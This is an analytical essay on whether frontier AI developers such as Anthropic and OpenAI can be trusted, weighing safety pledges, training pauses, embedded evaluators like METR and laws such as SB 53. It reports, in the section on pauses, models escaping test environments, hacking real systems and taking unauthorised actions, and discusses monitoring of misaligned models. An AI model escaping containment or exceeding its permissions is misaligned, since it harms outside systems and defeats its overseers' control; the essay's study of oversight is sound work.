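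On her account, much of the blame also lies with Anthropic's original decision to make the pledge, because a trustworthy party declines commitments it may be unable to meet. Karnofsky admits that in 2023 he already doubted whether anyone could protect model weights from states if powerful AI arrived soon. He assumed that companies knew better than he did and would object to requirements they couldn't meet. Anthropic accepted the requirements without having found a way to meet them, and the pledge brought it recruits and goodwill.

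Hawley says much less about how a commitment properly ends. If a company could cancel its commitments whenever it liked, it would never have an unfulfilled one, but if it could never cancel them, it would have to keep promises that had become harmful. Without an account of when a company is released from a commitment, we can't apply her standard to a policy that its author keeps rewriting. The standard does clearly imply that Anthropic's new policy makes the company easier to trust because it promises less, though people who need somebody to stop a dangerous model can also count on Anthropic for less.

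## What does a kept pledge show about a developer's reasons?

When a developer keeps a pledge, a hospital relying on that pledge learns what the developer did but not why. A flattering safety report is good advertising, so even a company that cares only about sales will publish one. The hospital can learn more about a developer's reasons from pledges that are expensive to keep, for example when an honest report would drive customers away.

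### Cheap and costly pledges

The following example uses invented numbers. The hospital thinks the developer is either *trustworthy*, meaning it treats people's dependence as a compelling reason, or *merely prudent*, meaning it keeps pledges when this serves its interests. The hospital initially gives each possibility a 50% chance.

Suppose a trustworthy developer keeps a cheap pledge with probability 0.95 and a merely prudent one keeps it with probability 0.90. If the developer keeps the pledge, Bayes' rule gives the new chance that it is trustworthy:

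(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.475 / 0.925 ≈ 51%

For a costly pledge, suppose the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. The trustworthy developer's figure is lower than before because a weightier reason is more likely to come up when a lot is at stake. The same calculation now gives 0.40 / 0.50, or 80%. A breach changes the odds too:

| Pledge | Trustworthy developer keeps it | Prudent developer keeps it | Chance of "trustworthy" if kept | Chance of "trustworthy" if broken |
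|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% | 33% |
| Costly | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% | 20% |

Keeping a pledge that is easy to keep barely changes the hospital's opinion of a developer, but breaking one changes it a lot, because the prudent developer is twice as likely to break it (10% against 5%). If each pledge is an independent test, one broken easy pledge cancels out about 13 kept ones, and a developer must keep 26 in a row to reach the 80% confidence it would earn by keeping one hard pledge.

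The cost matters only because it makes the two kinds of developer behave differently. If the law fined a developer for not publishing, and the fine exceeded the sales it would lose by publishing an honest report, both kinds would publish, and the hospital would learn nothing about which kind it had. The relevant cost is the net cost the developer expected when it made the decision.

The example fits Jones's and Baier's accounts better than rival ones. Hardin and Hawley can both count some prudent developers as trustworthy, but they would still learn more from the costly pledge, because it shows how much the developer will give up out of prudence.

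### Stronger safeguards, after a narrower standard

Anthropic's early policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 to any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. ASL-3 safeguards had to withstand persistent attempts to misuse the model for this and protect the model's weights from non-state attackers. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it had to treat the model as having crossed it.

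Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model was over the threshold, though it had not established that it was, so it did what the policy required.

Filters use computing power and can block legitimate researchers. Anthropic assessed the evidence itself, so it could have avoided these drawbacks by deciding that the evidence ruled out the danger. A merely prudent company might well have done so, which makes Anthropic's decision about the threshold fairly good evidence in its favour.

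The security half is less impressive. Eight days earlier, version 2.2 had changed a footnote about which attackers the standard covered. Until then, according to Anthropic's changelog, the standard explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, so the standard no longer required protection against a skilled employee who planned to copy the weights and sell them.

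Narrowing a pledge just before it falls due makes it easier to keep, so keeping it is weaker evidence that the developer is trustworthy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a trustworthy developer would meet either version with probability 0.95, while a prudent one would meet the original with probability 0.5 and the narrower one with probability 0.9. Someone who starts out 50% confident that a developer is trustworthy rather than prudent should become 66% confident if it meets the original, but only 51% confident if it meets the narrower version.

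Anthropic has a partial defence. It disclosed the change, which it called "a minor revision", and insiders are among the hardest thieves to stop because they need access to do their jobs. Its plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, included a programme against insider threats and a rule that nobody could access the weights without a colleague's approval. Nothing suggests that it abandoned those measures, although it stopped promising that they would be enough.

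On Hawley's account, Anthropic met its commitment as it stood on 22 May, but the account doesn't settle whether a company may narrow a commitment the week before. Baier would look at how Anthropic used its discretion. It did so well on the threshold and less well on the footnote. For Jones, the filters are the better sign because they address a danger the public can't protect itself from. Hardin could explain the whole episode by Anthropic's interest in launching on time with its reputation intact.

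A similar question came up in February 2026, about a threshold for models that could do the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic kept this pledge while sacrificing little, because writing the report didn't stop it from selling the model.

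### Refusing the Department of War

The same month, Anthropic made a much more expensive decision when it refused to lift limits on how the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, could use its models. According to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*, the department alleged that Anthropic was unwilling to offer its services for lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Amodei replied that the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demands.

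President Donald Trump accused Anthropic of trying to make the department "obey their Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". The department designated the company a supply-chain risk, which can also deter other government contractors from working with it. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a federal court in California ruled on 27 August that the designation was unlawful retaliation, though the ruling may not have ended the wider dispute.

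No safety pledge required the refusal. The limits were terms of use, which restrict the customer, and Anthropic could have changed them for one customer without breaking any promise in its safety framework. Some people may have read the published terms as an implied commitment, but that would be hard to establish.

Anthropic can't have known exactly how much the refusal would hurt it, but any company that defies the military in public should expect to lose business and make enemies. Its later victory in court doesn't make the refusal weaker evidence, because the company could not count on winning when it refused.

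Self-interest could also explain the refusal. In his November essay, Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some "responsible or positive practice". If giving in would have driven away researchers whom rivals were eager to hire, keeping them may have offset part of what the company lost by refusing. A company that doubts its models are reliable enough to control weapons also has reason to fear being blamed for an accident. But these explanations don't seem strong enough to make open defiance the safest commercial choice. A merely prudent company would probably have looked for wording that let both sides claim success.

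So the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic can act for reasons other than profit, but it is less clear what those reasons are. Amodei's phrase "in good conscience" would fit a concern for the people whom the military might watch or target, which Jones requires, but it would also fit a wish to avoid taking part in wrongdoing. Baier would ask whether the company wished those people well. Most of them are not Anthropic's customers, so Hardin could count the company as trustworthy to them only if its staff and reputation gave it an interest in their welfare. Hawley's account hardly applies unless the terms of use amounted to a commitment.

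The department can't easily complain that Anthropic let it down, since it knew the terms and Anthropic had given it no reason to count on them being dropped.

Anthropic also dropped its pause pledge in February. It accepted serious consequences for refusing some military uses of its models, but declined to stay bound to a pledge whose consequences might have been worse. It makes more sense to score Anthropic's trustworthiness separately in these two areas, as Jones's domains suggest, than to keep a single score that would have had to go up and down within weeks. It also makes sense to treat the refusal as very little evidence about whether Anthropic would hold back a dangerous model.

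### Pauses after models escaped

In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies got out of their internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks. At the start of September, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had also paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, its second pause, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

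Whether OpenAI was keeping a pledge when it paused depends on its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs safeguards before release, and a model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. If OpenAI had judged its models to be Critical and its safeguards inadequate, it had promised to pause. But both pauses followed containment failures, and a containment failure is not a measurement of capability. If OpenAI had made no such judgement, the pauses went beyond what the framework required.

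On either reading, we can learn little from them about OpenAI's motives. A company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers has to worry about lawsuits, regulators and its own systems. Even a selfish company would be reckless to carry on before finding the fault. Both kinds of developer in the example would probably have paused.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, was more encouraged, arguing that the pause was a positive sign and could be a guide for the future, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). She uses "pacing" to mean that developers give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than waiting for a fixed period. Axios added that nothing guaranteed OpenAI or Anthropic would take enough time.

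A pause also helps only if the developer has people who can use it well. Axios lists several recent departures from OpenAI, including its head of safety systems and its head of ethics, who had stayed less than a year. The second pause came about a month after the first, which suggests that OpenAI was willing to stop again but that its first repairs had not solved the problem. The evidence is therefore slightly more favorable about OpenAI's motives than about its competence.

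Hardin's account fits these pauses most easily, because OpenAI had a strong interest in not harming outsiders again. McGeer and Pettit's theory fits too, since the hacks made the public's reliance on OpenAI unusually visible. Hawley would need to know whether the framework applied before saying that OpenAI had kept a commitment. Jones would want to know whether OpenAI would have stopped if nobody outside the company could have found out. Baier would ask almost the same thing, whether OpenAI paused out of fear, because a company that pauses only while people are watching has to be monitored.

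Anthropic's summer pause has the same weakness, but it does show that a company may still do something after withdrawing its pledge to do it, which critics of the new policy may have doubted. The pause came about five months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause.

### A threshold met by expectation

Anthropic made its next notable statement about safety to investors. On 10 November 2026, nine days before its shares began trading, it amended its prospectus to say that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

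Zinner compares three versions of the relevant passage in Anthropic's prospectus. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred. That version also said Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, and deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding it. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

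Anthropic's pledge covered an expected doubling in the rate of progress as well as an observed one. This is sensible, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them, and a company that waited for the results would take precautions too late. Anthropic could perhaps have acted even sooner. METR, which read the unredacted August risk report, calculated from the report's figures that progress had already accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of the threshold of 2. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations thought it probably had not.

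Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic plans to do the following at this threshold:

- *Security research:* complete ambitious projects to protect its models against the world's best-resourced attackers.
- *Monitoring:* keep logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour, by staff or by AI systems.
- *Alignment:* examine Claude's tendencies systematically, partly by studying its internal workings, and test whether the examination methods themselves can be fooled.
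- *Filters:* become better at finding ways past its own safeguards than all the participants in its reward programme together.
- *Reporting:* publish its progress in Risk Reports, with at least one outside reviewer.

Much of this was already under way. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April and reached its goal for testing some of the filters in October. In 2025 the same admission might have forced Anthropic to stop, because its policy then required security against theft by states. By November 2026 the company's plan mostly required it to finish work it had started.

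Anthropic had other reasons to make the admission. Investors can sue a company that leaves something important out of a prospectus, and these investors may have welcomed the admission. Mowshowitz interprets the original filing as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to rivals if it fails. For anyone who accepts that plan, a warning that AI is speeding up research is also good commercial news. A company acting only out of prudence would therefore have been almost as likely to publish it.

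With milder consequences, the company is more likely to admit that it has met a threshold, which is better for the public. But people then learn less about the company's character from the admission. This is partly a side effect of relieving the pressure on staff that Karnofsky described under the old policy.

Hawley can credit Anthropic with doing what its policy said it would. Hardin can too, because Anthropic has an interest in keeping investors informed. Jones's idea of rich trustworthiness is harder to satisfy, because hardly anyone who depends on Anthropic for safety reads amended prospectuses. Outsiders also can't check the decision, because the forecasts behind it are largely unpublished. METR reported that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing material that included forecasts about future models. Baier would regard that as a lot of discretion to give a company about to sell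 shares.

### Six weeks without pretraining

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was holding back its next model. News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had paused. Eadicicco described a pause in general releases, and CyberScoop described a six-week delay to the latest model's public release. Nolan (2026) described a delay in training, although the article's headline was *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

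Amodei's essay describes separate decisions. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a paragraph in which he says that Anthropic delayed the *pretraining* of its next model, the long first stage of training, "by at least six weeks, from November to January", mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. In another passage, which CyberScoop quotes, Amodei says that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its filters against misuse were not good enough for them, and had limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

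A delayed release keeps an existing model from the public, but a thief or a careless employee might still misuse it. If the developer delays pretraining instead, there is no new model to steal yet.

Amodei presents these steps as voluntary. Anthropic's policy requires a delay if the company has a clear lead with a highly capable model, but he does not claim such a lead and writes that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The decision also went further than investors had reason to expect. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from Anthropic's filing that "pacing the frontier", Amodei's phrase for slowing progress so that safety work can keep up, was "not something they will do on their own".

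If Anthropic leads its nearest American rival by three months, or about 13 weeks, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of that lead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases, so the delay would use up between 12% and 23% of it. These are large losses in a race, provided that Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining in November.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have been reacting to something other than the delay, such as the rumours Nolan mentions of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion, so it could afford to wait six weeks more easily than most companies.

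According to Nolan, Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and was already moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build models. This may be better evidence than the delay, because reassigning the people who build models slows the models down. The other concession was smaller. Amodei wants developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to advance the next one, but Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

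Readers of StanislavKrym's post suggested less flattering explanations. One wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another noticed that the delay would end around the time the new Congress took office. A third thought a delay had become less dangerous for Anthropic because OpenAI had lost a similar amount of time and Chinese companies were falling behind. Nolan also reports pressure from critics, including more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

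Two commenters replied that faking a pause would be foolish. One thought Anthropic would lose trust for a very small gain, and the other expected that an employee would expose it. These are reasonable answers to the charge that the delay is a sham, but they don't rule out a real delay with a selfish purpose. For example, Amodei is asking for laws that would slow every developer, and his case is more persuasive if his own company has already slowed down.

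The delay is still better evidence than the summer's pauses. Amodei says no incident prompted it, so Anthropic did not have the obvious selfish reason to stop that a recent hack provides. If he is right about that and about the schedule, a merely prudent company would have been noticeably less likely to do the same. Outsiders can't see the schedule, however. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. If security is still inadequate in January and Anthropic waits, that will be stronger evidence than the first six weeks, because it will have given up a date it had planned for.

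On Jones's account, the delay counts in Anthropic's favour to the extent that the company acted because people depend on secure, well-behaved models. The stated purpose fits this well. The delay would also encourage Baier, since Anthropic used its discretion for the sake of people who could not have demanded the delay. Hardin can point to recruits, legislators and critics whose good opinion the company wanted. For Hawley, the delay is hardly a test, because Anthropic had not clearly committed to it.

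### Good conduct that nobody promised

On Hawley's account, good conduct that a developer never promised can support reliance but not trust. Anthropic's delay resembles the spare lunch that her colleague used to share. People may be glad of it and even plan around it. If Anthropic starts pretraining in January with its security no better than before, they will be disappointed, but they will have a much weaker complaint than if it had broken a promise.

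Even relying on a developer requires some reason to expect it to keep acting as it has. Anthropic paused or delayed training twice in about five months, which provides some reason. But it did so while OpenAI was also stopping, the public was alarmed and money was plentiful. The record is much weaker evidence of what Anthropic would do if a careless rival were about to overtake it and its suppliers were waiting for payment.

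Jones's account allows a more generous answer. Companies that break published promises attract accusations, so fear of accusation may explain why they keep them. Nobody could have accused Anthropic of breaking its word if it had started pretraining a model in November, so that fear does not explain its restraint. Concern for the people who depend on the company becomes a somewhat better explanation. Unpledged restraint can therefore be stronger evidence of trustworthiness than keeping a pledge that was easy to keep. Baier's account supports this conclusion, because restraint that no rule required shows how a developer uses its discretion.

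A company chooses when to be generous. Amodei writes that "at many points" Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice, in ways that are not obvious. A company's own list of its sacrifices will leave out the ones it decided were too great to make. A pledge helps because it fixes the test in advance. Nobody can count the delays that a developer considered and rejected, but if it promises to publish every report, outsiders can count the missing ones.

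Good conduct that a company hasn't pledged is therefore a reason for modest reliance while conditions stay similar. It can also support trust in Jones's sense, to the extent that selfish explanations for it fail. But it doesn't entitle anyone to more of it. That matters little to the farmer, who is safer for each week that a company delays a stronger model to improve its security, but a great deal to a researcher deciding whether to join. Amodei says that Anthropic hopes to formalise its voluntary steps over time. Until it does, a researcher who joins because of the delay is relying on a choice that the company remains free to reverse.

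## Do audits and laws support trust in developers or replace it?

Laws and outside evaluators can make it harder for a developer to reverse a voluntary step. But they also give the developer new reasons to take that step that have little to do with the hospital, such as avoiding a fine or a bad review. If enough people watch the developer closely enough, the hospital may be able to rely on it without trusting it.

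### Trusting someone you keep checking on

Baier called trust "a fragile plant" that may not survive an inspection of its roots, even if they were healthy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a person who trusts someone to drive straight home after work but secretly follows the car to make sure, which no longer looks like trust. Arnon Keren's explanation, in *Trust and Belief* (2014), is that trusting people involves seeing a reason not to take precautions against them, and the person following the car is ignoring that reason.

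Few philosophers think that every precaution destroys trust. Faulkner worries about "too much reflection" on the relationship, and nobody has found an easy way to say how much is too much. A parent who lends a teenager the car can buy extra insurance without trusting the teenager any less. A hospital that keeps its old model running for a month, in case the new one performs poorly, can still trust the developer's safety report. But a hospital that repeats every test in the report isn't relying on it.

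Surveillance can't hurt a company in the way it hurts friends and relatives, but it can still distort the company's work. If a developer's staff know that an inspector will look at five particular tests, they have a reason to work hardest on those five.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in her Reith Lectures, *A Question of Trust* (2002), that audits and targets in British public services had pushed teachers, doctors and police officers towards whatever was easy to measure, without making the public trust them more. She proposed better checking by independent people who understand the work and can explain their judgement to others.

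O'Neill also thinks aiming for more trust is a mistake, since swindlers would benefit too. People should aim to trust the trustworthy and mistrust the rest, which requires evidence of honesty, competence and reliability that they can assess for themselves. Publishing more information doesn't always provide this. A hospital with no testers of its own gains little from 200 pages of test results, but might gain a lot from two pages by someone who has checked them.

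In a 2013 talk, O'Neill said she trusted the shop where she bought her socks because it would take them back without questions. The shop had made itself vulnerable to her. A developer makes itself vulnerable in a similar way when it lets outsiders publish criticism it can't block.

Baier and O'Neill disagree less than they seem to. Baier's worry applies mainly to someone who keeps checking after entrusting something to another, while O'Neill is concerned with the evidence people need before they decide whether to trust. The hospital can read an independent review of the developer's testing, decide to trust the developer about its next report, and then let it work without checking on it.

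### Keeping a pledge under threat

A developer that would publish its reports anyway is still trustworthy in Jones's sense after lawmakers introduce a fine for not publishing. Similarly, most people would refrain from murder even if it were legal, so the law against it is no reason to trust them less. On Hawley's and Hardin's accounts, even a developer that publishes only because it fears the fine can sometimes count as trustworthy.

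The threat of a fine makes it harder to tell developers who comply willingly from those who comply out of fear, but outsiders can still learn something from what a developer does where the law leaves it a choice. If the law allows a brief report a month after release and the developer publishes a full one on release day, outsiders can ask why it did more than the law required.

A penalty might also weaken a good motive. Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), studied day-care centres in Israel, some of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. One explanation is that parents had previously felt bad about keeping the teachers waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. In Jones's terms, the parents had been punctual partly because the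 teachers depended on them, and the fine replaced that reason with a price. Parents are not companies, but the study suggests that if fines are small, managers at rich developers may come to treat the fine for a missing safety report as an ordinary cost of launching early.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had started to receive that access by 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment and desks in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can make them redact certain sensitive information, according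 to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Its other evaluators, including the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

Anthropic argues that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it lets evaluators such as METR see the material and publish their conclusions, with as much of the evidence as they can. The hospital then has to trust METR's account of the evidence rather than Anthropic's.

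Anthropic says that evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR took no payment for its first assessment under high access, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR acknowledges that other developers have also given it access and free use of their models, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. This is a modest conflict of interest compared with that of an accountant paid by the client. METR's dependence on access is more serious, since Anthropic promised access voluntarily and could presumably withdraw it.

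### What METR found in the risk reports

METR was already reviewing Anthropic's Risk Reports before its staff began working inside the company. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from models that automate AI research. Anthropic planned changes to the report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original, so readers could see how Anthropic had responded to the criticism.

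The next review, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), covered the August report's section on misaligned models, meaning models with aims their developer did not intend. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

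These findings mostly concern competence. If the models are safe because they are weak, that reassurance won't last as they get stronger, and Anthropic will then need methods that METR doubts it has. The finding about monitoring also concerns signalling, because readers of the public version had reason to expect more of Anthropic than readers of the internal version did.

The terms of this review provide some evidence about Anthropic's reasons. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any of the text, but it redacted nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions while it reviewed their draft. A veto might never have become public, so fear of embarrassment is a weaker explanation than usual for Anthropic's restraint. But a company that hoped to persuade people that outside evaluation works would also have let a critical review through.

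METR had much more access for its November assessment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

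That figure matters because a doubling is the threshold in Anthropic's policy, and the evidence falls on both sides of it:

| Measure | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of benchmark scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
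| The index with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |

The wording of a public statement can matter a lot when the underlying estimate is so uncertain. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

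In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic can reply that the public sentence matched its best estimate. That is a fair defence against a charge of lying, but it doesn't answer the complaint about signalling. Readers of the public version would have concluded that the threshold was still ahead, when the private version left the question open. An official deciding how soon to prepare new rules needed to know that it was open.

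METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not prevent METR from stating its main conclusions about risk, but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep competitors from getting information that could speed up their work. METR published a list of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

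This only partly meets O'Neill's standard. Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have reached a different conclusion, and readers can't check the evidence themselves. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, told TechCrunch that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Outsiders can't repeat an analysis of redacted data. But readers do learn how much they are taking on trust, which they could not have learned from Anthropic's report alone.

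Embedded evaluators can also observe how a company makes decisions, which other outsiders can't. If METR's staff are in the building when a team decides whether to delay a launch, they may hear the team's reasons and notice whether anyone mentions the public. So far METR has mainly used its access to measure progress and risk. These measurements are evidence of Anthropic's competence and the accuracy of its signals. A study of how the company makes decisions would be the first outside evidence of its reasons that doesn't rely on inference from its conduct.

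### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman responded to Amodei's promise on 12 September by pledging embedded evaluators with employee-level access at OpenAI too. Ten days later, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported the principles OpenAI wanted assessors to follow, including giving it time to fix problems before they published. Such a delay makes sense for a security hole that a criminal could use, but less sense when assessors find that a developer has broken its own policy, since people may need to act on that news at once.

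On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. METR will search OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he welcomes it. The other two are Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or undermine their developers, and Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explain their terms, which are narrower than METR's at Anthropic:

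| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected alignment tests |
| What the company may redact | Certain sensitive findings | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
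| Further limits on publishing | No veto | Needs OpenAI's attestation, or independent proof, to use what employees say | Nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce says its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and also approves the staff Transluce sends. Transluce takes no payment, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research insisted on a similar right to explain the limits of its work. These rights matter because readers will assume an evaluator examined everything if it can't say what it was unable to examine.

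The ban on discussing internal models is the most worrying restriction, because OpenAI's autumn pause followed an incident with a research model that the public could not use. Transluce will still send its complete findings to the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. The committee will therefore know more when it decides whether to do so, although the public will learn less than it should. An audit can thus improve a company's competence even when it does little for outsiders.

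NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz agrees, but he credits OpenAI for choosing good assessors when it didn't have to choose any. OpenAI calls this a first phase, and Transluce expects broader access early in 2027, but they haven't settled the details, so the pledge is unfulfilled but not clearly broken. The way OpenAI described the programme is easier to criticise. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling its promise to the White House and didn't mention Altman's stronger promise. People who were counting on Altman's promise still don't know whether OpenAI intends to keep it.

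### What California's law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, better known as SB 53, turns some voluntary practices into legal duties. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Most of it applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Such a developer must:

- *Framework:* write and publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with reasons.
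- *Reports:* publish a report with each new frontier model, including a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks and of the part that outside evaluators played.
- *Incidents:* tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- *Honesty:* make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risks from its models, its management of them or its compliance with its framework. The law makes an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

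The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. That is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered, and far less for the leading developers. The publicity of a lawsuit would probably worry them more than the fine.

The law doesn't specify how strict a framework has to be. A developer must keep a promise to pause while it is in the framework, but can remove it if it publishes its reasons. It can also leave its most ambitious promises out of the legal document entirely. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 and said that the RSP would remain its voluntary safety policy. It is therefore doubtful that California could have enforced the pause pledge even while it was in force.

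SB 53 may also discourage ambitious pledges, because a developer that promises less is less likely to break a promise. Hawley need not object to this caution, but the hospital might prefer a strict framework that the developer sometimes fails to meet over a vague one that it never breaks.

The law also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the authorities, or a manager with power to investigate, about a specific and substantial danger or a violation of the act. Large developers must provide an anonymous channel for such reports and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on how they are responding. Employees in other jobs, such as sales, would have to rely on other laws.

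Most of SB 53 concerns signalling. It requires developers to state what they will do and penalises them if the statement is false. The whistleblower rules support this by giving the state a source of information that the company doesn't control. The penalties give developers a reason to comply, but for Jones it is the wrong kind of reason, and for Hardin it is only as good as the framework the developer wrote for itself. The law does little to address competence, since a developer can fully follow a framework whose tests are weak.

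### New York, Europe and the investors

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and creates an office to oversee developers. Its main duties begin on 1 January 2027.

The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes further on substance by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce the systemic risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand access to a model to test it and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, the limit would be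 $1.5 billion, which few managers would accept in order to launch early.

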